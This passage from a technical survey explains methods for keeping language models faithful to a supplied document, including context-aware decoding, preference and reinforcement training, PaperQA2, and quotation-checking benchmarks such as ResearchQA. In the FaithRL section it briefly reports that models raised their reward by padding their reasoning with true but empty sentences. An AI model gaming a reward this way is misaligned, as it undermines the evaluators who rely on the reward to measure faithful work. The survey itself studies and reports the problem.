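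The obvious drawback is that a knowledgeless model could not tell a doctor that a later trial contradicts the blood-pressure paper, because it would never have learned about either trial by name. Someone extracting results from forty papers may still prefer a model without that outside knowledge.

### Adjusting the scores without retraining

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which leaves the model unchanged and needs no training. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Context-aware decoding computes the scores twice, once with the document and once with only the question, and combines them:

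adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives the ordinary scores. Suppose the blood-pressure paper reports 240 patients, but the figure in the model's memory is 420. If each number is a single token and a = 0.5, the scores might be as follows.

| | With the paper | Without the paper | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
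| 240 (in the paper) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| 420 (remembered) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.80 |

The paper raised the score of 240 by 1.5 and lowered that of 420 by 0.8, but the model still narrowly preferred 420. The rule adds another half of each change, which makes 240 the model's choice. If these were the only two options, the probability of 240 would rise from 45% to 72%.

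Shi and colleagues set a = 0.5 for summaries of news articles and a = 1 for questions whose passages contradict what the model learned. On the swapped-name passages from Longpre and colleagues, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. The adjustment also raised the model's score on the original passages from 23.8% to 34.0%.

LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had a lot of room to improve. FLAN-T5, which had been, gained much less. Its larger version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the swapped passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to FLAN-T5 having already trained on those questions.

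### When the adjustment does harm

Later work suggests a more general reason for that fall. The rule favors tokens that the document made more likely, and a correct answer that the model already knew may not be among them. Suppose the model remembers the right enrollment, 240, and the paper confirms it. The paper also mentions the 36 dropouts, which the model had never heard of. With a = 0.5 again:

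| | With the paper | Without the paper | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 (correct) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.05 |
| 36 (the dropouts) | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.50 |

Context-aware decoding can replace a right answer from ordinary decoding with a wrong number from the same paper. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a similar error with a name. Asked who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*, a model given a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" correctly answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary decoding, but "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

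Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. At a = 1, context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' knowledge and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where 7.1% of the answers that had been right became wrong. At a = 2, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points.

Based on the figures for a = 1, the method helps overall only if more than about a fifth of the questions involve a contradiction (7.8 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 0.79). This estimate is rough and comes from short passages, but real documents probably contradict a model less often. A reader also can't tell in advance which questions will involve a contradiction.

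Lee and colleagues reduce the harm by separating two things that change when the document is removed, the evidence and the instruction to use it. Their method compares the normal prompt with one that keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it, and with another that keeps the instruction but substitutes an unrelated passage. It weights the two comparisons separately. The method gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding.

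It also helped the models abstain when a passage lacked the answer, raising the share of correct "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%.

Telling these models to follow the passage even against their own knowledge raised their score on swapped-name passages from 56.9 to 60.3, and adding the new decoding method raised it to 66.8. The decoding method can therefore help small models even when they already have a strict instruction. The strongest models may benefit much less, since every model in Jeripity Venkata's test followed a one-sentence document when told to.

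Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, studied passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. One example is the question of when the United States normalized relations with China. The correct answer is January 1, 1979, but the passage mentions a major announcement in 1978. Without the passage, the model answered correctly. It answered "1978" when given the passage, and context-aware decoding didn't help.

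Their remedy is to use the scores computed without the passage whenever the passage hardly changes the scores and the model is confident without it. On misleading passages like this one, about 74% of the tokens came from those scores. The method deliberately lets the model answer from memory, which improves factual accuracy here and suits someone who wants the true date. For someone who wants only what the passage contains, both "1978" and "January 1, 1979" are wrong, and the model should decline to answer.

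### Training a model to prefer the document

Preference training adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two answers to the same question more likely relative to the worse one. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built pairs of answers from passages with false facts. In one passage, the footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the head of state of the United States. When the model is asked for the head of state of Moore's country, the better answer is Komšić, as the passage implies, and the worse one is Charles III.

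They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures how far training has moved each answer from its original probability:

shift = log(probability in the trained model / probability in the original model)

loss = −log σ(β × (shift of the better answer − shift of the worse answer))

Training reduces the loss. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the better answer has gained much more than the worse one. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior.

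When a passage was altered to contain one false fact, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 24.0% of the time before training and 74.3% after. The best prompt raised this to 58.0% without training. Training on only the better answers raised it to just 24.8%, so the contrast with the worse answer seems to matter. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions without supplying a document, changed by about two points at most. The models therefore seem to have kept their knowledge and learned to give it less weight when a passage is present.

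Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on conflicts and did not extensively test ordinary retrieval. The trained behavior does not always carry over to new formats. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained with Context-DPO. Its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 72.9% on the kind of question used in training, but fell from 52.0% to 37.5% on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test that also has false passages.

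### Rewarding answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Si and colleagues used a form called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. They produced 10,000 examples by having GPT-4o write passages and questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database. Some passages stated the answer directly, while others required several steps to reach it, included irrelevant material or contained false facts.

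Models rewarded only for correct short answers learned to copy pieces of the passage and lost the ability to write long answers. Si and colleagues therefore had the model write its reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one. To score the long answer, they gave it to the model in place of the passage and checked whether the model could still reach the correct short answer. With these rewards, Llama-3-8B's average score over eleven tasks rose by 22.6%.

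That test of the long answer has an important gap for grounded answering, because an answer with the right enrollment figure would earn the full reward even if the model added from memory that chemists first developed the drug for migraine.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) more directly rewards a model for giving answers that its context supports. The reward comes from a model judge's answers to questions such as whether the context supports the answer "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Adding this reward to one for correct answers made a model more faithful to its context than the correctness reward alone, but slightly less accurate. The judge could in principle catch the remark about migraine, but the quality of the training depends on the quality of the judge.

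### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Rewarding a model for its final answer also strengthens the reasoning it wrote before that answer, even if it misread the document. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found that such misreadings are common in small reasoning models. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions about news articles, the article supported its answer 67% of the time but supported every sentence of its reasoning only 6% of the time. Some of those sentences were just transitions, and the figure was 39% when only the steps that mattered for the answer were counted.

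The researchers then took cases where the model's original answer had been correct and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported steps. The model got 59% of these questions wrong. This figure overstates the danger because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five for each case. Still, it shows that a model can answer correctly despite a misreading that would matter for the next question.

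The FaithRL training method uses a small checking model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the document. If the final answer is wrong, every part of the output gets the same penalty. If it is right, supported sentences get a reward of 1 and unsupported ones get −1. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the program also cuts the reasoning off just before it and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two continuations of the same beginning. Removing this step made the results much worse.

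The models increased their reward by writing sentences that were true but added nothing, so the researchers had to penalize repetition. The table shows averages over five sets of questions.

| | Supported answers | Answer accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, before training | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Reward for the answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 90.1% | 69.3 |
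| Reward for the answer only | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

Rewarding only the answer made Qwen3-1.7B less faithful, while FaithRL improved both models on both measures. The gain in faithfulness was small for Qwen3-1.7B, which was already quite faithful.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, report a similar pattern with a different checker. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average share of reasoning steps with support fell from 67.7% to 63.6% when only answers were rewarded, and rose to 74.6% when supported steps were rewarded too. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 78.3%, 76.1% and 79.1%, so the benefit was smaller for the larger model. One of the models used to measure these results had also helped label the checker's training data, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular standards. Measurements with a second model showed the same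 pattern, however.

Training with step-level rewards might discourage a model from using the background knowledge it needs to read a research paper, or from writing that knowledge down, and these tests would not reveal the problem. Pham and colleagues require each step to come from the context or follow entirely from it. If the blood-pressure paper never defines "single-arm", a strict checker will reject any step that explains the term.

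### From short passages to full papers

None of these studies tested its method on full research papers. Most used Wikipedia passages, news articles or synthetic text. Nie and colleagues limited training prompts to 2,048 tokens, about a sixth of the length of the average paper in PeerQA. It is unclear whether a model that learns to follow one paragraph will also follow a result it has to assemble from a table, a footnote and the methods section.

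Context-aware decoding would take little extra computation to try on a research paper. According to *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), the model processes the document once and the question and answer twice. For a 12,000-token paper and a question and answer totaling 200 tokens, the repeated processing adds less than 2% to the computation. The method from Lee and colleagues would roughly triple it, because both of its altered prompts contain a full-length document.

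Long answers are a more serious obstacle. Both sets of scores depend on the words the model has already written. Once an answer has described the trial in a sentence or two, the model can predict much of the rest without the paper, so the difference between the two sets of scores probably shrinks. The adjustment would then be weakest late in an answer, where a model might start adding material from memory.

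Reward training needs a scorer that can judge answers about long documents. *LongRM* (2025) trains one to rate, from 0 to 10, how well the document supports an answer. The training prompt gives the scorer key clues selected from the document and tells it to ignore any other knowledge. A supported claim could lose marks if the selection missed the relevant passage.

Most readers could not use these methods. Training requires access to a model's weights, and the decoding methods require its token scores with and without the document. Tao and Agrawal could not run their method on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service did not provide those scores. People using a commercial model can still choose the instruction and text they give it, and check the answer afterward.

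## PaperQA2: a system that finds passages, summarises them and cites them

Another way to keep a model to its sources is to control the text it is given, which works even with a commercial model. PaperQA2 searches the scientific literature for passages relevant to a question, uses a model to summarize them, and then uses a model to write an answer from the summaries. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), most of them at the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, describe and test the system in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*. Its scores are out of date because its models are from 2024, but newer systems work in much the same way.

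### From a question to an answer

One test question asks which of four base editors, tools that change single letters of DNA, most efficiently produces a particular mutation in human T cells. PaperQA2 is run by an agent, a language model that chooses which tool to use next. The agent starts by writing a keyword query, and services such as Semantic Scholar return about a dozen papers. When the system can get a paper's full text, it splits the text into overlapping passages of about 2,250 tokens.

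The agent's training affects its choice of keywords. If its training suggests that one editor will perform best, it may search for that editor and miss a paper that compares all four. This can skew the evidence, but it doesn't add unsupported claims to the answer.

The system then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and keeps the top 30. No model writes text at this step, so no outside content can enter. However, the ranking may drop the passage that contains the answer.

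Next, a model reads each of the 30 passages separately, together with the question. It summarizes whatever might help answer the question and rates the passage's relevance out of 10. Its prompt includes an instruction not to answer the question. The summaries of the 15 highest-rated passages go on to the final step. Each summary is 200 to 400 tokens long, so the answering model reads at most about 6,000 tokens instead of the about 34,000 in the original passages.

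Summarizing keeps out a lot of irrelevant text, but it is also the step where outside knowledge can most easily enter. The summarizing model is given the question and may have learned an answer in training, and nothing checks its summary against the passage. Suppose it summarizes a passage from the blood-pressure trial and adds that chemists first developed the drug for migraine. The answering model receives this remark under the trial's name and will probably cite the trial for it. Comparing the answer with the summaries would not reveal the problem, because the remark appears in both.

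*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a newer search system for life-science papers, avoids this risk. Its model returns only the identifiers of relevant sentences, and a program copies those sentences from the paper, so the model can't reword them. It can still choose misleading sentences.

If PaperQA2 rates a summary 8 or higher, the agent can also look up papers that cite the summary's source or are cited by it. The new papers go through the same steps. The agent can repeat any of these steps until it has enough evidence. It used an average of 14.5 papers per question.

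Finally, a model writes the answer and cites a source for each part. Its instructions are to cite only the supplied sources, and to reply "I cannot answer" if the summaries are insufficient. The answer should be "based on the context", but the prompt doesn't explicitly forbid outside knowledge, so the model could cite a supplied source for something it learned in training. The prompt also includes a warning that the summaries may be inaccurate, but the model has no passages to check them against.

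### Questions that abstracts and memory cannot answer

Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote from papers less than three years old. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature, so the experts favored obscure intermediate findings. They based many of the wrong options on other details in the same paper. They also tested draft questions on ChatGPT, and the team dropped questions that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source.

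LitQA2 questions are still hard to answer from memory. *EMBL AI Librarian* tested GPT-5.4, a much newer model, on 91 of them without the answer options. It answered 17.6% correctly from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with the sentences that *EMBL AI Librarian* selected. The web-search score may be slightly inflated, because other sites have copied some LitQA2 questions from the public release. Skarlinski and colleagues had to discard some human results after finding that a Google search returned the answers.

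Every question includes the option "Insufficient information to answer this question", which lets a system decline to answer. The two main scores are precision, the share of attempted questions that a system gets right, and accuracy, the share of all questions that it gets right. The table shows how declining would affect the scores of an invented system on 100 questions.

| | Answered | Right | Precision | Accuracy |
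|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 73 | 73% | 73% |
| Declines the 20 it is least sure of | 80 | 68 | 85% | 68% |
| Declines the 60 it is least sure of | 40 | 38 | 95% | 38% |

By declining 20 questions, the system avoids 15 wrong answers and loses five right ones, so its precision rises. Declining counts as a right answer only on the few LitQA2 questions that are deliberately unanswerable, so it can't raise accuracy on the rest.

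### PaperQA2 and human experts

Nine people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science also answered LitQA2 questions. They had about a week and could use any online tool except AI. The last three columns give approximate numbers per 100 questions, and the numbers for people are calculated from their two scores.

| | Precision | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
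| PaperQA2 | 85.2% | 66.0% | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| People | 73.8% | 67.7% | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 got about as many questions right as people did but gave half as many wrong answers, because it declined more often. The "superhuman" in the paper's title refers to PaperQA2's precision on this test, not its accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had little reason to decline because they earned a bonus for each right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. They might have been more precise if wrong answers had cost them money.

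Skarlinski and colleagues did most of their engineering with 147 of the questions, then added 101 new ones to check that the system had not become too specialized. With GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy hardly changed, at 64.4% on the old questions and 63.7% on the new ones. But precision fell by about ten points with each of the three models they compared, to between 82% and 83%. The new questions may have been harder, but the lower figures are probably a better guide to precision on unseen questions, and they are still above the human score.

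### What each step contributes

The researchers also tested the system with one step removed or changed at a time. Accuracy fell significantly when the answering model got the original passages instead of summaries. But when a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries.

A fixed sequence of steps did worse than an agent that could go back and search again. Following citations clearly helped the system find the right paper, but the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. Summarizing ten passages instead of one raised accuracy considerably, but going from ten to thirty added little. Accuracy was highest when the answering model received five summaries, and precision was highest when it received fifteen. The researchers had expected the reverse, because more text should be more likely to contain the answer but also add distractions.

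These experiments measure whether answers are right, not whether they are faithful to the source. If the model added the right answer to a summary from memory, that would raise the score. The system also sometimes chose the right option without citing the paper the question was based on, either because another source helped or because it had read enough to guess.

### Experts check the citations

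A more direct test of faithfulness used encyclopedia-style articles that PaperQA2 wrote about 240 human genes. Four experts graded statements from these articles and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, without knowing which were which. They judged whether the cited source supported each statement, not whether the statement was true. They could also accept background that an undergraduate biology student would know, a looser standard than Jacovi and colleagues use.

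The cited sources supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. Of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements, 12 had errors of reasoning, such as claiming more than the source did. Another ten had a citation problem, such as citing the wrong source for a claim that another source probably supported. The grading was imperfect, since experts agreed on 31 of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded.

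The experts checked statements against the original papers, so they could catch material that a summary had added. Some errors arose between the summaries and the answer. While developing the article writer, the researchers most often saw it confuse one gene with another or misread a table. To address this, they had the summarizing model record which gene each passage was about and switched to a better program for extracting text from PDFs. In the graded sample, only two of 171 statements confused genes, and the experts reported no table errors.

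### One paper instead of thousands

Much of PaperQA2 is unnecessary for someone who already has the paper, because searching and following citations only help to find papers. LitQA2 is hard largely because the right paper is difficult to find, so PaperQA2's 66% accuracy on it doesn't measure how well the system would answer questions about a paper it was given.

Ranking would also make little difference. The average paper in the researchers' sample was about 16,000 tokens long, or roughly eight passages. All eight would be among the top 30, and the answering model would receive a summary of each. The system would summarise the entire paper, with a risk of error in each summary. A strong model can now read the whole paper directly, and on PeerQA this worked better than retrieving passages.

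Searching many papers also brings in findings from other trials. If the reader asked about only one trial, those findings are outside content, even when the answer cites them properly. For questions about a single paper, the most useful parts of PaperQA2 are its citations and its option to decline to answer.

### Training the agent

In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) used a version of PaperQA2 to train agents. The agent gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining. If it has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is:

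*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is more than 0.1 only when *p* is above 0.55, so in principle the agent should decline whenever it is less than 55% sure. In practice, the researchers trained the model to imitate high-reward attempts, which gives it a less direct incentive to decline when unsure.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first on a larger model's successful attempts, then on its own. Its accuracy on LitQA2 questions held out from training rose from 30% to 72%. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89% when the researchers took the most common answer from repeated attempts. They excluded attempts in which the agent declined to answer, so this figure doesn't measure how well it recognizes missing evidence. The test had only 49 questions, and the agents searched a prepared collection of about 5,500 papers instead of the whole literature.

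The training taught the small model which tools to use and when. Separate model calls inside the tools still wrote the summaries and answers, and the reward depended only on the final choice, so the higher score is not evidence that the summaries became more faithful.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Systems that search for papers are hard to compare because some have access to more papers than others. *AstaBench*, by Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), gives every agent the same search tools and only papers from before a fixed date. Its more than 2,400 research tasks include 75 LitQA2 questions. After testing 57 agents, the researchers concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance, but that conclusion also covers coding and data analysis and is now over a year old.

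*LitTraceQA*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark in which a system searches 27,487 papers on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The system returns the relevant papers, the location of the evidence and an answer. Each is scored separately, which distinguishes failing to find the right paper from failing to find the evidence in it. The strictest score requires all three to be right. The benchmark has 55 public examples, 26 of which rely on a single paper. Its makers had not yet documented any human review of the questions.

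*Lit3R* (Ise, Kumagai and colleagues, 2026), *TRACE* (Gupta and Godara, 2026) and *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) report results on 71 further questions with hidden answers.

| | Papers (F1) | Evidence (F1) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Table cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ise and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.74 | 100% | 31% |
| Gupta and Godara | 0.97 | 0.68 | 98% | 35% |
| Chauhan | 0.76 | 0.44 | 92% | 24% |

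The best of these systems found nearly every paper and answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but it was much less reliable at locating the evidence. It lost some points on technicalities. Gupta and Godara note that a citation to the page next to the official one counts as wrong, and different versions of a paper can have different page numbers. All three systems were poor at filling in tables, where they must supply exact values instead of picking an option.

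Chauhan traced many of the evidence errors to retrieval. An early version of that system showed the model only the four pages of a paper that ranked highest for the question. These included the right page about half the time. When these included the right page, 45 of the 48 locations the model gave were correct. When they didn't, the model was allowed to return nothing, but it cited something in 31 of 45 cases, and 24 of those citations were wrong. Chauhan fixed this by giving the model the whole paper.

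Even then, a separate check found that the cited pages supported only 39 of 67 answers or parts of answers on the public examples. Among multiple-choice answers, 22 of the 25 supported ones were correct, as were 15 of the 16 unsupported ones. The sample is small, and the check used only extracted text, so it may have missed support in figures. The model may also have drawn on training data that included some of the papers, which date from 2024 and 2025.

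If this system withdrew its unsupported answers, both of its LitQA2 scores would fall. Accuracy would drop from 90% to 54% and precision from 90% to 88%, because the unsupported answers were right at least as often as the supported ones.

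## ResearchQA: requiring word-for-word quotations and checking that they exist

When a system cites only a page, the reader still has to find the sentence that supports the claim. A word-for-word quotation saves that work, and a program can search the paper to check that the quotation exists. Saba Imran and Debanjum Singh Solanky of the software company Khoj built *ResearchQA* around this check in 2026. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind had first trained a large model to quote its sources four years earlier.

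### Training a model to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's system, GopherCite. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to write in a fixed format an answer, the title of a document and a quotation from that document. The documents came from Google Search, or the user could supply a single text.

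The fixed format let the researchers rule out invented quotations. Once the model opens a quotation, a program blocks every token that would not continue a passage in the supplied documents. If the model has written "36 patients", and the document contains that phrase only in "36 patients dropped out", the model can then write "dropped", end the quotation or start another one. Even without this restriction, Gopher copied passages perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training on about 5,000 examples.

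But checking that a quotation exists doesn't guarantee that it is useful. Paid raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. Before any fine-tuning, with only a few examples in its prompt and the restriction on its quotations, Gopher passed both tests 20.7% of the time on questions that asked for explanations. It passed 42.1% of the time when it wrote only an answer and a program then picked the sentences closest to it in wording, though that version also chose among eight attempts.

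Menick and colleagues used about 33,000 human comparisons to train a reward model to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. They used it to train GopherCite further and to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate answers. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of the questions that asked for explanations, though each set had only about 120 questions. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, the rates on the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

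These scores are out of date, but some of GopherCite's weaknesses could affect any system that quotes. The model wrote its answer before its quotation, which allows the post-rationalisation that Wallat and colleagues describe. The reward model was given only the quotation, without the surrounding document, so training could not penalize a quotation that was misleading out of context. Some correct answers also have no sentence to quote. For example, a paper on a single-arm trial may never state that nobody took a placebo.

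A supporting quotation also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers reasonable and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

### Machine-written questions about 494 papers

*ResearchQA* has 6,211 questions about 494 open-access papers in eight fields, ranging from mathematics to history. As in QASPER, each question concerns one paper, but here a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the questions, the expected answers and the lists of supporting passages. The Khoj team checked some of them, but no outside experts validated even a sample. (An unrelated benchmark from 2025, also called *ResearchQA*, has 21,400 questions based on survey articles in 75 fields.)

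The questions are of four types, which the blood-pressure trial can illustrate.

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Finding one passage | How many patients enrolled? |
| Comprehension | Explaining a passage in new words | Why do the authors think the drug works? |
| Multi-hop | Combining distant sections | What share of the enrolled patients dropped out? |
| Adversarial | Noticing a false premise or a missing topic | How far did blood pressure fall in the placebo group? |

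Khoj ran the test through its own reading product, Open Paper, which searches the paper and requires the model to attach a quotation to each claim. Eight models from 2025 and 2026 answered the same 100 questions. In early trials, the strongest models answered about as well when they received the PDF directly, without Open Paper's search or quotation rules. Requiring quotations therefore seems to make answers easier to check without making them much more accurate.

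### Finding a quotation in damaged text

Programs that extract text from PDFs often damage it, so a plain search can miss an accurate quotation. Suppose the blood-pressure paper contains the sentence "Thirty-six patients dropped out before the final visit." The extracted version might read "Thirty-six pa- tients dropped out before the fi nal visit", with "fi" stored as a single joined character called a ligature.

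The matcher in *ResearchQA* cleans the quotation and the paper in the same way. It rejoins "pa-" and "tients", turns the ligature back into two letters, and makes curly and straight quotation marks the same. It then searches the paper for the quotation. If the stray space in "fi nal" still prevents a match, it removes all the spaces from both texts and searches again.

The Khoj team considered using a similarity score instead, but rejected it because an invented quotation on the right topic could pass. A trained model would convert the quotation and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. This would cope with damaged text, but it would also accept "Sixty-three patients dropped out before the final visit", which means nearly the same thing except for the one detail that matters.

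The ResearchQA team also asked a model judge whether answers were supported, without showing it the paper, and every system got the top score of 5. Giving the judge the whole paper would have cost more, and the team expected the judge to be too lenient towards plausible paraphrases.

A string search makes mistakes of its own in both directions. Suppose a model makes two claims about the blood-pressure trial and quotes the paper for each:

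| Claim | Quotation | Extracted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure stayed down after treatment. | "the effect lasts after treatment ends" | "We do not know whether the effect lasts after treatment ends." | Found |
| Thirty-six patients dropped out. | "Did not complete treatment: 36 patients" | "Did not complete treatment: Enrolled: 36 patients 240 patients" | Not found |

The claim about lasting effects passes because its quotation is in the paper word for word, although the full sentence it comes from leaves the question open. The claim about dropouts fails, even though it is correct and accurately quoted, because the extraction program mixed up two columns of a table. To catch the unsupported claim, a checker has to judge whether the passage entails it, which is much harder than finding a string.

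### Covering every section that matters

A model could quote accurately and still leave out half of the evidence, so *ResearchQA* also measures section coverage. For each question, the benchmark lists the sections that an answer must draw on and one or more acceptable passages from each. The model gets credit for a section if it quotes any of that section's acceptable passages.

Suppose a question needs evidence from the methods, results and discussion, and the benchmark lists three passages from each. A model quotes one listed passage from the methods, one from the results, and two passages that are in the paper but not on the list. It has covered two of the three sections, for a score of 0.667. Its precision, the share of its quotations that are on the list, is 2/4 = 0.50.

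An earlier version of the benchmark measured recall over all the listed passages. The same model would have scored only 2/9 = 0.22 on that version, mostly because it did not prove the same points three times with different passages.

The table shows the main results. The judge rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| | Quotations found in the paper | Section coverage | Precision | Refusal score | Judge's accuracy score |
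|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.955 | 0.723 | 0.870 | 5.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 0.902 | 0.647 | 0.783 | 4.970 |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.0% | 0.776 | 0.744 | 0.783 | 4.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 0.755 | 0.776 | 0.870 | 4.910 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.9% | 0.876 | 0.569 | 0.739 | 4.980 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 0.843 | 0.716 | 0.739 | 4.802 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.5% | 0.913 | 0.491 | 0.652 | 4.990 |
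| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.478 | 4.745 |

The judge's accuracy scores range only from 4.745 to 5, so they barely separate the models. The Khoj team concludes that current models get the facts right but differ in the evidence they cite. That is plausible, but the judge was a poor test of it. It compared each answer with the expected answer without access to the paper, so it could easily miss an unsupported addition that sounded right. The judge was also a Gemini model, and it gave a perfect score to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the expected answers.

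The quotation scores are hard to interpret. Between 15.5% and 30% of the quotations were missing from the extracted text, but *ResearchQA* doesn't report how many were invented, how many were paraphrased and how many were missing because of extraction faults. Seven of the eight models scored within six points of each other, so the missing quotations may have a common cause, such as damaged text. Models that can read PDFs received the original file, but the matcher searched the extracted text, so these models could lose credit for copying a table correctly.

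Extraction faults probably aren't the whole explanation, though. GLM-4.7 works only with text, so it presumably received the extracted version with its faults, but 16% of its quotations still failed to match.

A model might also lose points for putting its quotations in the wrong format. On Product Hunt's *Open Paper* page, one of the product's makers says that Gemini follows the citation format particularly well and that GPT is "so-so". The results show no sign of this for GPT-5.4, which had a larger share of its quotations found than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

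Coverage trades off against precision, much as recall does. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, has the second-highest coverage and the lowest precision. Low precision is not necessarily a fault, since an unlisted passage may still support the answer well, but it may mean extra work for a reader who has to check every quotation.

Questions that combine sections were the hardest. On these, the share of quotations found ranged from 44.4% to 82.1% across models, while on lookup questions no model fell below 70.3%.

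### Questions with a false premise

The refusal score covers the adversarial questions, and its name is misleading. An answer passes if the model declines completely or if the matcher finds every quotation in the answer in the paper. The score does not measure whether the model noticed the question's false premise.

Suppose a reader asks how far blood pressure fell in the blood-pressure trial's placebo group, although the trial had no such group. One model replies that it fell from 152 to 140 and quotes "The average upper reading fell from 152 to 140." This wrong answer passes because the quotation is real. Another model correctly replies that every patient took the drug, but its answer fails because it quotes a table that the extraction program scrambled.

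The scores also rest on very few questions. All eight, from 0.478 to 0.870, match 11, 15, 17, 18 or 20 passes out of 23 questions, so one question moves a score by about four percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 differ by two questions, which could easily be chance. The nine-question gap between the best models and GPT-OSS-120B is stronger evidence of a real difference.

GPT-OSS-120B's low score probably reflects poor quoting more than a failure to notice false premises. It failed the quotation test on 12 of these 23 questions. The judge also rated the answers for accuracy, and no model averaged below 4.478 out of 5, a loss of at most 12 points over all the questions. An answer that contradicts the core of the expected answer should get 1, losing four points, so no model can have received that mark more than three times. The judge may have been too generous, but this conclusion would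 change only if it was wrong about most of the 12 answers that failed the quotation test.

An earlier definition of the score accepted only quotations from a short list of passages that refuted the premise, so a correct refusal failed if the model quoted other relevant evidence. When the Khoj team changed the definition, the same models scored about 65 points higher. The new definition, however, can pass bad answers. A better score would check separately whether the answer rejects the premise and whether its quotations are real. The first check would need little new data because the benchmark already records what is wrong with each adversarial question.

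### Products that return cited passages

Some commercial products avoid invented quotations by not letting the model write them. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature for developers who use its Claude models. The software splits each document into sentences, Claude produces pointers to the sentences that support a claim, and a program copies out those sentences. *EMBL AI Librarian* works in much the same way.

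The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that the pointers are valid. It also reports that the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant passages, but gives no figures.

Close to 100% of the quotations from a system like this should be found in the paper, whether or not they support its claims. The check that separated models in *ResearchQA* would therefore be almost useless for evaluating it. The remaining risk is that the model points to the wrong sentence, or to one that means something else in context.

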